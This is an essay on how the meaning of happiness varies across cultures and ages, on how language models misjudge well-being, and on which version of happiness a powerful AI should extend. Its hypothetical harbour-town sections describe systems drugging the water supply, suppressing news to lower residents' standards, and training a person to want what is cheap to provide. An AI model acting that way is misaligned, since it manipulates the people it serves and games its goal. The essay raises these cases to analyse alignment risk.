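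Delle Fave and colleagues think the history of the words may partly explain why Norwegians, Americans and New Zealanders mentioned circumstances more often than speakers of Romance languages did when defining happiness. The Norwegian word *lykke* covers luck and living conditions, and "happiness" shares a root with "happen". But 85 per cent of New Zealanders also gave at least one psychological definition, about the same as in Portugal and Italy, so the word's history seems to have only a weak influence.

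These answers are also ambiguous, because someone who says that happiness is being with good friends may be explaining what makes people happy rather than what happiness is. The words "for you" in the question encourage such explanations, and may also discourage answers about luck, since few people would name being lucky as their personal ideal.

The sample was also not random. Local researchers recruited participants in public places and by word of mouth, and 93 per cent had full-time jobs. Apart from Norway, the study includes few of the countries where the luck sense is most prominent in dictionaries, and it omits Germany, Russia, Japan and South Korea.

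### Younger and older Americans

Even within one country, people can connect the same word with different feelings. In *The Shifting Meaning of Happiness*, Mogilner, Kamvar and Aaker (2010) collected 12 million blog sentences containing "I feel" or "I am feeling". They then picked out those that contained "happy" and either an excited word, such as "ecstatic" or "giddy", or a peaceful one, such as "calm" or "relaxed". For comparison, they also counted excited and peaceful words in all the sentences.

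| Age of blogger | Sentences with "happy" | Excited share, with "happy" | Excited share, all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teens | 636 | 65% | 60% |
| 20s | 998 | 60% | 59% |
| 30s | 149 | 46% | 52% |
| 40s | 31 | 23% | 42% |
| 50s | 18 | 11% | 38% |

Older bloggers felt less excited and more peaceful in general, but the change with age was much steeper when they wrote about being happy. The steepest part is based on very few sentences, since the 11 per cent for people in their fifties comes from two excited sentences and 16 peaceful ones.

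A survey of 386 American adults had similar results. People in their teens and twenties tended to be happier if they felt excited more of the time, while people over 40 tended to be happier if they felt peaceful more of the time. But the youngest and oldest groups had only about 15 people each.

In an experiment, 74 adults listened to an exciting and a peaceful version of the song "Such Great Heights". Those aged 18 to 25 felt happier during the exciting version (2.77 against 2.36 on a five-point scale), while those over 50 felt happier during the peaceful one (3.03 against 2.20).

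Mogilner and colleagues conclude that the meaning of happiness shifts as people age, because their attention moves from the future to the present. The song experiment is better evidence about what makes people happy than about what they mean by "happiness", because a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old could have the same feeling in mind and get it from different music. Like the rating surveys, these three studies can't separate the effects of ageing from those of generation, as Mogilner and colleagues acknowledge.

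Still, the results give reason for caution about national definitions. Nearly nine in ten of the "happy" sentences came from people under 30, so a system that learned what "happy" means mostly from blogs would mainly learn what it means to young people.

### One word with two senses

A more basic objection to the dictionary evidence is that two senses of a word are not two theories of one thing. "Bank," for example, can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Haybron distinguishes happiness as a state of mind from happiness as a life that goes well for the person living it. He warns that people who confuse the two end up in disputes that are only about words.

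The luck sense is closer to a life going well than to a state of mind. A Norwegian who uses *lykke* for a lucky escape and an American who uses "happiness" for a good mood are talking about different things, and they might agree about both. If so, a welfare-learning system needs to identify which sense each speaker means, rather than resolve a conflict of values. Context usually makes the sense clear. In French, for example, *bonheur* means good fortune when someone says they had the *bonheur* of meeting a person, and a feeling when they cry "*quel bonheur*" at the thought of a holiday.

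The objection defeats the simplest reading of the dictionary study, that people in 24 nations believe happiness is luck. But the comparison with "bank" only partly holds, because the two meanings of "bank" are unrelated in ordinary use, whereas luck and good feeling are connected. The Estonian dictionary, for example, describes an *õnnelik* person as someone who is lucky and *therefore* has reason to be glad.

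Beliefs about luck can also shape beliefs about feeling. According to Oishi's 2018 chapter, Koreans tend to think that each person has a fixed amount of happiness, like luck, so being happy today leaves less happiness for tomorrow. The senses of "happiness" are hard to separate in English too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Happiness* cite survey evidence from Phillips and colleagues (2011) that the everyday concept of happiness mixes psychology with evaluation.

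The linguist Anna Wierzbicka offers a different reply. She argues that even when two words both refer to a feeling rather than to luck, the feelings may differ. In *A cross-linguistic & cross-cultural perspective* (2004), she recalls a novel in which a woman tells her Egyptian aunt that she left her husband because they weren't happy together. The aunt asks, baffled, "Who's happy, child?" The niece thinks a marriage should normally provide happiness, while the aunt considers happiness so rare that lacking it is no reason to leave.

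In *What's wrong with «happiness studies»?*, Wierzbicka tries to state such differences exactly by defining each word with about 65 simple concepts, such as "good", "want" and "happen", which she and other linguists believe every language can express. By her definitions, a person in a moment of happiness feels something good, as people do when they think that something good is happening as they want and that they can do something as they want. A person in a moment of *bonheur* feels something *very* good, as people do when they think that something very good is happening and that such things don't often happen to people.

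The two feelings differ in strength and in how rare they seem, and only the English one involves getting one's way. This explains why an English speaker can say "I'll be quite happy to do it" about a small favour, while a French speaker would use a weaker expression such as *volontiers* ("gladly"). It may also explain a mistranslation in 2009, when English-language newspapers reported that President Nicolas Sarkozy wanted France to measure happiness. French reports used *bien-être* ("well-being"). Wierzbicka writes that many French speakers would find the idea of measuring *bonheur* somewhat bizarre.

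This reply is stronger than the dictionary count because it compares like with like. A system can pick the correct sense of *bonheur* and still get the feeling wrong. A system that learned from English uses of "happiness" might aim for a pleasant dinner every evening, while one that learned from *bonheur* might aim for one reunion with a long-lost brother. It is unclear how much *bonheur* would remain if an AI could arrange such events every week.

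But Wierzbicka's evidence is also thin. Much of it consists of phrases from bilingual dictionaries and passages from Romain Rolland's novel *Jean-Christophe*, whose English translation dates from 1913. A novelist writing about a dreamy, musical child will naturally describe intense feelings. The definitions are one linguist's careful judgement, and a better test would ask many French and English speakers which everyday events they would describe with each word.

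Oishi and colleagues suggest two ways to find out whether the luck sense matters in practice. Researchers could ask people how lucky they feel as well as how happy they feel, and then control for luck when comparing countries. They could also study how people make decisions. Many Americans choose where to live or retire partly by asking whether they would be happy there. People who think of happiness as luck may ask this less often, because they can't choose to be lucky. If so, an AI that learned only from people's choices could infer that Germans or Norwegians care less about happiness than Americans do, when they may just not expect their choices to bring it.

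## Tests of language models: whose happiness they have learned

Developers would probably build a welfare-learning system on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text. Such a model has already learned some idea of happiness, which could be wrong. It might mispredict how satisfied people say they are, or misdescribe how they want to feel. It might also describe everyone accurately but still treat one group's ideal as the goal for all of them. The evidence is best on satisfaction, and there is much less on how people want to feel. On goals, the evidence is mostly the advice that models give.

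### Predicting how satisfied people say they are

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B on the World Values Survey, which interviews national samples about their lives and beliefs. They took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries and turned each person's answers into a short profile covering age, education, health, income, sense of freedom, country and other facts. Each model used the profile to predict how satisfied that person was with life, from 0 to 10. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none was its developer's strongest even then, so current models may do better.

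For comparison, the researchers fitted two ordinary regression models to data from 80 per cent of the people and tested them on the rest. Both were off by 1.37 points on average. GPT and Llama were off by 1.57, Gemma by 1.80, and Claude by an amount in between.

This comparison favours the regressions, which had learned from about 51,000 people's satisfaction scores, while the language models had seen none. Another useful baseline is a guess that ignores the profile altogether. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere*, gives the averages this requires. People's answers averaged 7.0 with a typical spread of 2.3, so guessing 7 for everyone would be off by about 1.8 points if the answers were roughly normally distributed. By that standard, GPT and Llama achieved slightly more than half of the regressions' improvement, and Gemma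 achieved almost none. Gemma's predictions averaged 6.0, a full point too low. (The survey's own scale starts at 1 rather than 0, which may have added a little to the models' errors.)

All the methods did worst on people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below, and the language models did especially badly there. An AI that relied on such predictions would be least accurate about the people who most needed help.

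The models also missed most of the differences between countries. Even among people with similar incomes, health and jobs, average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the American level, and Llama's within 0.2. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were more satisfied than similar Americans, but the models predicted about the same satisfaction or less. Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe had the lowest scores, but the models predicted scores only slightly below average.

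Errors tended to be larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet access. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this to training text that comes mostly from rich, well-connected countries. That is plausible, but low satisfaction is hard for any method to predict, and it is common in some of the poorest countries in the sample. Gemma also doesn't fit the pattern well. Its errors were smallest in Iraq and largest in Mexico, as one would expect from a model whose predictions are too low everywhere.

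The models underestimated how strongly satisfaction is associated with income and a sense of freedom. They overestimated the importance of unemployment and poor health, and three of the four also overestimated the importance of education. Income matters more for satisfaction in poorer countries than in richer ones, but the models applied nearly the same relationship to both. *Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Simulating Regional Psychological Structures* (2025) found a similar problem with personality. More extraverted people reported being happier, but among the simulated people, the more extraverted were less happy.

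These are errors in predicting people's answers, which depend on local words and answering habits as well as on welfare. A model that ignored differences in those words and habits would predict the answers badly without necessarily being wrong about people's welfare. But it is hard to excuse the models' similar predictions for Ethiopia and the United States this way, because the survey found such a large gap between the two countries.

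### Unicorn voices and an added fact

A welfare-learning system will have to judge things that appear nowhere in its data, so it matters how a model generalizes from familiar cases to new ones. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this by giving the models fake research papers that linked, for example, listening to unicorn voices to higher life satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion to lower satisfaction. They then added one new detail to a person's profile, chosen from a series that ran from details close to the unicorn voices, such as "Hear messages from mythical beings", to details close to the dinosaur companion, such as "Keep an ancient dragon as a pet".

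GPT, Gemma and Llama predicted that satisfaction would fall gradually along the series, although the papers covered only its two ends. When the researchers swapped which end was good, the trend reversed. Fake papers on unrelated subjects had no such effect. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction, but too little to be statistically significant.

The researchers conclude that the models rely on superficial associations between words and lack conceptual understanding. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the statements that were close in wording were also close in meaning. A person who trusted the papers about unicorns might also guess that messages from other mythical beings were good for people. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need statements with similar wording but different meanings, such as "a peaceful street" and "a peaceful mind".

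In the experiment, three of the models extended a finding to similar cases without any evidence about those cases. That is a reasonable way to make a first guess, but it would be a poor basis for reorganising a town.

The researchers also tried to correct the models' overestimates for sub-Saharan Africa. They told Claude that people in the region tend to report lower life satisfaction than people in many other regions, then asked it again about 14,000 people in 14 countries. Claude had first rated Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe about level with the United States or above it. After the correction, it rated all four significantly lower, and its errors there fell substantially, though a gap remained.

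But the added sentence also changed the predictions for Latin America and other places that it didn't mention. Since the sentence gave Claude part of the answer, the improvement doesn't show that Claude had learned why people in Ethiopia are less satisfied. The researchers tried the correction on only one model, so it is unclear whether it would help the others. They conclude that language models should not replace asking people about their own lives.

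### Whose values the answers resemble

Many more studies have compared models' stated values with those of different populations. In 2024, Tao and colleagues gave ten questions from international values surveys to five GPT models. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the study as finding that all five gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's real ones in 71 to 81 per cent of cases.

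This bias may favor rich countries more than Western ones. *Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 Instruct, by then an old model, with people in 64 countries and territories on 47 questions about social values. The model's answers were closer to those of people in richer countries, and a country's wealth predicted the match better than whether it was Western. The model matched East Asia and Russia fairly well. Models might therefore reflect people's ideal feelings less well in poor countries than in East Asia, although most research on those feelings compares East Asians with Americans.

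The tilt also appears in a wider range of models. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) placed ten models, including some from China and one developed for Arabic, on a standard map of cultural values. Under neutral instructions, all ten landed in the half of the map associated with self-expression, where rich Western countries also lie. The Arabic model was no closer to Arab values than the others. The study therefore attributes the result more to the test, a set of ten English questions designed for people, than to training data.

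These results don't show how the models rate calm or excitement, because the values surveys cover matters like trust, religion, authority and divorce. A model could match typical Dutch answers on all of them without matching Dutch ideas of how it is best to feel.

### Calm and excited ideals

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, tested ideal affect directly. They told GPT-4o, from the American company OpenAI, and ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, to imagine being a person and rate how often they would ideally like to feel each of 39 states. They asked each model 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese. The table compares the results with the average ratings people gave in the meta-analysis by Tsai and colleagues.

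| | Ideal excitement | Ideal calm |
|---|---|---|
| Models, English prompts | 4.52 | 4.93 |
| Models, Chinese prompts | 4.12 | 4.72 |
| People, all groups | 3.54 | 3.95 |

Based on the 2006 studies, Hu and colleagues expected a model reflecting human culture to rate excitement as more desirable in English and calm as more desirable in Chinese. English prompts raised the ratings for both, which the researchers count as a departure from the human pattern.

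This looks less strange given the newer human data. On the original ratings, European Americans want both excitement and calm more than East Asians do, by roughly 0.3 and 0.2 points. The models' ratings differ between prompt languages by 0.40 points for excitement and 0.21 for calm, which is closer to the newer pattern than to the old contrast.

This match could easily be a coincidence. When the models described their ideal state freely, English prompts also produced more excited words and more calm words, so English may bring out stronger answers in general. ERNIE also rated excitement higher than GPT-4o did (4.65 versus 4.00), even though Chinese people want excitement less than European Americans do.

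The ratings are also too high to be much use as a guide. In English, ERNIE gave calm the maximum rating in all 100 runs and rated excitement above 4. With the questionnaire's usual labels, that means wanting to be calm all the time and excited more than most of the time, which nobody could do. People's own ratings conflict in the same way, but less severely, and they leave more room to prefer one feeling over the other. A system with ERNIE's ideals would have little basis for choosing between the harbour town's quiet plan and its festivals.

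Hu and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback gave the models the cheerful manner of a helpful assistant, and that this manner hides whatever cultural differences they had learned. This is a reasonable guess, but the study included no models without that training.

Pictures followed the old contrast much more closely. The researchers had two image generators, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Baidu's iRAG-1.0, draw a person succeeding at an important goal. DALL-E 3 produced 113 excited scenes and 2 calm ones. iRAG-1.0 produced 41 calm scenes, but still almost twice as many excited ones (79). American and Taiwanese picture books differ in a similar way, mainly in how many calm smiles they contain. Two other AI models classified the generated pictures, and no person checked their work.

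These tests measured the models' default answers. Hu and colleagues did not ask the models to answer as a Korean student or a Japanese pensioner, so the results can't show whether a model would describe a particular group's ideals correctly, exaggerate them or fall back on the stereotype of an excited West and a calm East. No one seems to have tested this directly yet. GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 are also no longer current.

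### Recognising feelings in different languages

A model also has to recognise feelings before it can promote them. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on short everyday scenes in seven languages. The models chose from 14 emotions to say what the person in each scene would feel. Native speakers of each language supplied the correct answers, which can depend on culture. White lanterns, for example, suggest mourning to many East Asians but may look peaceful or festive to other people.

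The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 47 per cent on scenes described in text alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62 per cent in English and 30 per cent in Japanese. The researchers chose scenes that seemed likely to divide cultures, so the models would probably do better on ordinary ones.

Most models chose high-arousal emotions too often and low-arousal ones too rarely. On scenes with pictures, they overused surprise and amusement and underused contentment and embarrassment. The scenes concern how people would feel, not how they want to feel, so this doesn't show that the models undervalue calm. The study's group of pleasant low-arousal emotions also includes awe, desire and sympathy, which are not very calm. But a system with this bias could easily overlook someone's contentment, whatever ideal it was trying to promote.

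Social media may be one source of the bias. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) found that American posts on Twitter expressed more arousal than Chinese posts on Weibo, in both pleasant and unpleasant moods. Models trained on such posts learn from what people choose to share, which may leave out calm moments such as a quiet evening at home.

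Switching to the local language does not reliably help. On Japanese scenes with pictures, the model Gemma 3 27B was right 30 per cent of the time with Japanese instructions, 44 per cent with English and 39 per cent with Arabic. But *Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists a 2024 study in which models matched people's values better when the researchers used the culture's main language. The effect may depend on the model and the task, so developers would have to check it for each language.

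### From describing an ideal to promoting it

A model that rates calm at 5 when asked to imagine being a person might not promote calm when someone asks it for help. No system in the studies covered here pursued happiness over time, so the studies can't show that a model has adopted one group's ideal as its goal. Giving advice comes closest to pursuing happiness, because it can change what people do.

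In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The prompts represented users from ten countries. Two other AI models scored each answer from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first), and Jeripity Venkata compared these scores with each country's answers to the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes in the training data.

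The comparison is shaky because the survey had no questions about these dilemmas. The study used attitudes to divorce as the local standard for arranged marriage, and the importance of religion as the standard for a dilemma about mental health. Nigeria has the most collectivist survey score of the ten countries and Japan the most individualist, so a model that gave everyone the same moderately individualist advice would produce much the same pattern. The Japanese result could therefore arise without stereotyping. The models were also slightly more deferential than the survey standard when a user considered challenging a manager, so they weren't individualist about everything.

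Advice that matched local opinion more closely would not always be better for the person asking. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen questions about values. The models whose answers were less like those of people in rich Western democracies, such as BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 per cent more likely to give answers that conflicted with human rights, especially on gender. Some models agreed that a husband should always know where his wife is, and a woman asking for advice about her marriage might not want that view even if most people around her held it.

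People also differ in what they want an AI to be like, which matters for any system meant to promote their happiness. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked European Americans, African Americans and Chinese people to imagine their ideal AI. European Americans cared more about controlling the AI, and preferred one with little autonomy and no emotions that would care for people without needing care itself. Chinese respondents cared more about feeling connected to the AI and were more willing to let it influence them. African Americans' answers partly resembled those of both other groups.

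These results from two surveys are preliminary, but they fit the earlier finding that European Americans care more than Hong Kong Chinese about influencing others. A system could therefore learn exactly how calm someone wants to be and still help in a way the person dislikes. One user might like an AI that quietly adjusts the lights and the diary, while another would rather have an AI companion that suggests a walk. Chinese respondents were more open to influence, but they were describing an ideal AI, presumably one they could trust, so their openness is not a reason to give a real system more power over them.

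## Which version of happiness should a system extend?

A system that can change people's lives has to choose between different groups' ideal feelings, even if it describes them all correctly. Several versions of happiness fit the records of ordinary lives equally well, so more records won't settle the choice. But developers can work out what would happen if a system followed each version, and compare the reasons for following it.

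### Why ordinary cases leave the question open

Armstrong regards happiness as a bundle of correlated features, and he, Franklin and their co-authors think all human concepts outside mathematics work this way. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he adds that human values have no true essence for an AI to find. If that is right, a system can learn the bundle perfectly and still not know which feature matters when the features no longer occur together.

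Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* points out that countries rank differently depending on how happiness is measured. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives on a ladder scale, Latin American countries when they report positive emotions, and African countries when they rate how meaningful their lives are. Yet people still agree that a millionaire who spends his days surfing and playing with his children is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain.

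Alexander imagines a child who learns the word "happy" from examples. Her parents call a millionaire happy and a prisoner sad, and eventually she uses the word correctly. Then she hears about a Finn who rates his life highly but feels little positive emotion, and a Costa Rican who feels a lot of positive emotion but rates his life lower. She will have an opinion about which of them is happier, but she didn't learn it from the examples, and another child taught with the same ones could give the opposite answer. The two children might agree on 99.9 per cent of questions about happiness and never notice that they mean different things by the word.

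We can't tell from statistics which child is right. A line through the middle of the data would be the correct compromise only if someone could measure both features on a common scale and had already decided they matter equally.

Alexander compares the situation to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share the route from Balboa Park, in San Francisco, to West Oakland, so passengers travelling within that stretch can take any of them. Further out, one line ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. This comparison is bleaker than the one in the essay's title, because people with the strongest grip usually have strong arms too, whereas the best possible world by one standard can be dreadful by another.

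Researchers could ask people whether the Finn or the Costa Rican is happier and add the answers to the data. This would help with Finns and Costa Ricans, but people would disagree, and a powerful system would soon create stranger cases. Alexander limits the argument to people who, like him, think that morality depends on our own conception of it. Someone who believes in objective facts about what is good for people can say that one of the two children is wrong, but the examples the children learned from still wouldn't show which one.

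A learning system will settle on some version of happiness, possibly for a bad reason. Franklin and colleagues describe a classifier trained on pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass. It may learn to tell white backgrounds from green ones, because that is the simplest difference between the two sets. A welfare-learning system might likewise favour whichever sign of happiness is easiest to detect. An open-mouthed smile is probably easier to recognise than quiet contentment, so the system could extend excitement for a reason unrelated to anyone's welfare.

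### One town, four extensions

Suppose the harbour town now has a far more capable system than the two that compared its spending plans, one that can raise stimulation, ease and material security almost without limit. The residents have asked it to make the town happy, and its training data are consistent with four different ways of extending the meaning of "happy".

If the system extends excitement, it starts with concerts and boat races. Residents get used to them, so next year's events have to be bigger. Quiet Sundays and sleep count as lost time. Because a little danger can be exciting, the system also has a reason to leave some dangers in place. Eventually it may find that putting a stimulant in the water supply produces more excitement than any festival.

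If a system extends calm, it first makes changes that most people would welcome, such as quieter streets and less paperwork. Then it removes whatever still agitates people, including exams, contested elections, first dates and the football match against the next town. Each removal makes the town's residents a little calmer, and they would be calmest if nothing were at stake.

Life satisfaction is different because people judge it against a standard. The system can raise it by improving people's lives or by lowering their standards, and lowering standards is often easier. To lower them, it might build a museum about the town's worst winter and play down news from richer places. If it measures satisfaction with a ladder whose top is the best possible life, it scores higher when residents can't imagine anything much better than what they have. It could then reach a perfect score with modest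 amounts of stimulation, ease and security.

A system that extends good fortune builds sea walls and hospitals and sets up a large savings fund. It spends almost nothing on festivals or quiet, because good fortune lies in people's circumstances. Twenty years later, nobody loses a home to a storm. The system has no reason to check whether the residents are delighted or bored.

In the early years, all four systems would probably repair the harbour and open a clinic, since poverty and illness get in the way of every version of happiness. A visitor to the town then could not tell which version the system had learned.

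### Luck that someone controls

Neither Oishi's dictionary study nor Armstrong's writing on happiness addresses one peculiarity of good fortune, so the argument below is derived from the meaning of luck and is not a published result.

Calling someone lucky usually implies that their circumstances are favourable, that things could easily have gone otherwise, and that the outcome was not their own doing. A powerful system affects each of these differently.

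Suppose a fishing boat's catch is worth 100 on half its trips and 20 on the other half, for reasons the crew can't control. The average is 60. One simple measure of luck is how much better a trip turns out than the crew had reason to expect, so a good trip is lucky by 40 and a bad one unlucky by 40. The system then learns to track fish so well that every catch is worth 100. The crew's circumstances have improved by 40 on average, but they now expect 100, so their luck is zero on every trip.

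A better system would not change this result. As long as people's expectations are accurate, good and bad surprises cancel out over time, however large the catch. The system could create lucky moments by bringing back the bad trips, or by deceiving the crew into expecting too little, but neither seems like something a benevolent system should do.

The catch is still not the crew's own doing, and their skill now matters less than before. But the system intended them to have it, so it is more like a wage or a present than luck. People who think happiness comes from fate might not recognise it as happiness.

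Most crews would surely take the guaranteed catch, so it is reasonable for the system to treat luck as favourable circumstances and drop the element of chance. This also fits how Oishi's team counted luck. But it loses the sense that such things rarely happen, which Wierzbicka considers part of *bonheur*. That loss has little bearing on good feeling if luck is merely a second sense of the word, but it matters more if part of the joy comes from knowing that things might have gone badly.

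### Whether ideal feelings are evidence about welfare

Excitement and calm are candidates for the kind of happiness a system should extend only if how people want to feel is relevant to what is good for them, and the main theories of well-being disagree about whether it is.

For a hedonist, an ideal rating is at best a forecast of enjoyment. Someone who rates calm 5 presumably expects a calmer life to be more pleasant. Such forecasts can be wrong. People who wanted excitement, for example, overestimated how much they would enjoy a thrilling ride. A hedonist would therefore rather measure enjoyment directly. Ideals could still matter as a cause of enjoyment, since people who wanted calm got more pleasure from a Ferris wheel. But hedonism by itself offers no objection even to a system that teaches residents to want calm, if this makes a quiet town more pleasant for them.

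A desire theorist takes the ratings more seriously, because they record what people want. But a person may want a feeling only as a means to something else, as the leaders in the card games probably did. A rating of how often someone wants to feel excited doesn't show what they want the excitement for.

An objective-list theorist would first ask what belongs on the list. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes research on flourishing that covers health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. On a list like that, a pleasant feeling is at most one entry, and its value may depend on the occasion. Feeling perfectly calm at a friend's funeral, for example, would suggest that something was missing. On this view, people's ratings of how they would ideally like to feel mainly show which feelings their culture admires, and a culture can admire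 the wrong ones. The ratings may still be useful as a warning, because someone who never feels the way they would like to may lack something on the list.

These theories agree about ordinary life but diverge beyond it, so choosing one wouldn't avoid the problem of extension. *Convergence and Compromise* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) gives the example of hedonists and people who equate well-being with satisfied preferences. Both groups want everyone to be healthy. But a life increasingly optimised for pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second group would consider a poor life.

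Ideal ratings therefore deserve some weight, but not much. A system has better grounds for relieving someone's chronic pain, which all three theories normally favour, than for making them calmer because of a questionnaire rating.

### Whether more is better

Each of the four towns became strange because the system kept going without any basis in the data. A system that raises happiness without limit extends an idea that most people in the surveys by Krys and colleagues did not endorse. The idea came closest to acceptance in north-western Europe. For someone whose ideal is 7 out of 9, a natural extension might be to reach 7 and stop.

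A mathematical result also favours setting a point at which things are good enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models a world with a finite number of possible states. People give each state a value between 0 and 1, and an AI learns values that are wrong for some share of the states. The researchers call the AI's values catastrophic if the outcome is bound to approach the worst possible for people as the AI becomes more powerful.

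If people regard no state as perfect, a single error in an AI's values can lead to serious harm. In one example, an AI controls two railway switches and values three of the four settings exactly as people do. It values the fourth, in which two trains crash, most highly, so it eventually chooses that setting.

If people regard some states as perfect, the AI has to make many more mistakes for its values to be catastrophic. Suppose people consider 200 out of 1,000 states perfect. The AI must undervalue all 200 and also give one of the worst states the highest rating, which makes 201 errors instead of one. Cross and colleagues explain that people who value many states highly are less picky about where they end up.

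This result supports aiming for enough happiness rather than as much as possible, but it doesn't directly support a low ideal. The surveys don't show what people think of someone who is happier than their ideal. If being happier is just as good, a large range of outcomes counts as perfect, but if it is worse, the target may be as narrow as a maximum. Avoiding catastrophe in this strict sense also doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

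Most people in the surveys wanted to be more satisfied than they were, so for quite a while a system should do the same thing for them whether its goal is "enough" happiness or "as much as possible". The choice of goal matters once people reach their ideal. Until someone has a good argument for continuing past that point, it seems wiser for the system to stop and ask, because it can always add more later.

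Another precaution is to limit how hard the system optimises. Cross and colleagues mention the quantilizer, a design that picks at random from, say, the best tenth of the available actions instead of always taking the best one. If drugging the water supply is one extreme plan among thousands of decent ones, a quantilizer probably won't choose it.

### The version that dominates the training data

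If developers don't think about the question, their system will probably extend whichever version of happiness is most common in its data. One advantage is that nobody at the company has to pick an ideal for everyone else. Common usage is also a sensible place to start when learning what a word means.

The most common version of happiness in a dataset depends on who produced the data, such as the mostly young bloggers in the study by Mogilner and colleagues. Training can make this worse. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), current methods for training language models on people's preferences treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging. A system trained that way could learn the majority's ideal and treat other people's ideals as noise.

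Better sampling would answer part of this objection. If developers matched their data to Gallup's samples, the dominant version of happiness would be a calm life. That version would reflect a real majority, but a majority's preference is a poor reason to give a calm life to the minority who prefer an exciting one, especially when the system could ask them. Even a perfectly representative sample of ordinary lives would not show what the majority's ideal implies in a town with unlimited festivals.

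### Each person's own version

Asking people individually respects differences that a national average conceals, but it works best for people whose ideals stay the same, and many people's change. A woman who moves from Taipei to Los Angeles at 25 might like quiet evenings at that age. At 40, running a sales team, she might want to feel energetic. At 75, after retiring, she might care less for excitement, as older people in the surveys tend to. A system that relied on her first answer would spend decades serving a wish she had dropped, while asking her every morning would lead it to mistake passing moods for ideals.

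A system couldn't work out a migrant's ideal feelings from her background. In the 2006 studies, Chinese Americans wanted calm more than both European Americans and Hong Kong Chinese did, so a migrant's ideal doesn't have to fall between the ideals of the old country and the new one.

The system would also influence how she wants to feel. A short card game and an eight-week meditation class each shifted people's ideals, and a system that managed someone's home for decades could presumably shift them much more. If its reward depended on closing the gap between how she feels and how she wants to feel, it could either give her what she wants or teach her to want what is easy to provide, such as quiet evenings instead of concerts, which cost more.

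*Constructive Alignment* (2026) offers a partial answer, which is to judge the whole path from its end by asking whether the person, with the preferences they have by then, wishes things had gone differently in some readily available way. This works well for the migrant, who can look back at 75 and say whether her energetic forties were worth it, but badly for someone the system has trained to love quiet, because she will look back and approve. To catch such cases, one could also ask whether she would have agreed beforehand to the way the system changed her, and compare her with similar people it left alone.

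Some people's ideals can also be extended in more than one way. In *“Generalised” models*, Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian in the 1980s who is both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. These loyalties could both be strong and fit together well enough at the time, but when Yugoslavia broke up a few years later, such a person had to decide which mattered most. Similarly, a resident may love both festivals and quiet evenings without ever having had to decide which she would give up.

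### The version people would hold after reflection

If people's present ideals rest partly on mistakes, a system might instead extend the ideals they would have after correcting those mistakes. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed this as the goal for a future AI far more powerful than humans. In the paper's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request without helping him. There is a sense in which Fred really wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his "volition".

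The proposal applies this idea to all of humanity. The AI would estimate what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if we had grown up together for longer. It would then act on the wishes that agree with one another.

Yudkowsky names three things that should make the AI do less as they increase. "Spread" means the AI can't predict what someone would come to want. "Muddle" means the person's wishes conflict, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. He also says the AI should need much more agreement to bring about a specific future than to prevent one.

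This would work well for some disagreements about happiness. A woman might seek out thrilling holidays because she remembers them as more enjoyable than they were. If she knew this, she would probably want fewer of them. A manager who wants to feel energetic only for the sake of work might notice this and stop wanting it in retirement. The distance is short in both cases because each would readily agree after hearing the explanation.

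Other disagreements might survive any amount of reflection. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) doubt what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that people would agree on one ethics under ideal conditions. They point to disagreements that persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. Forethought adds that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement is little evidence that they would still agree after much more.

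The method of reflection also requires someone to decide which arguments count as persuasive and how far a person's views may move from their starting point. A Buddhist and an ambitious entrepreneur might disagree about both, and each could reach a conclusion that confirmed the view they started with.

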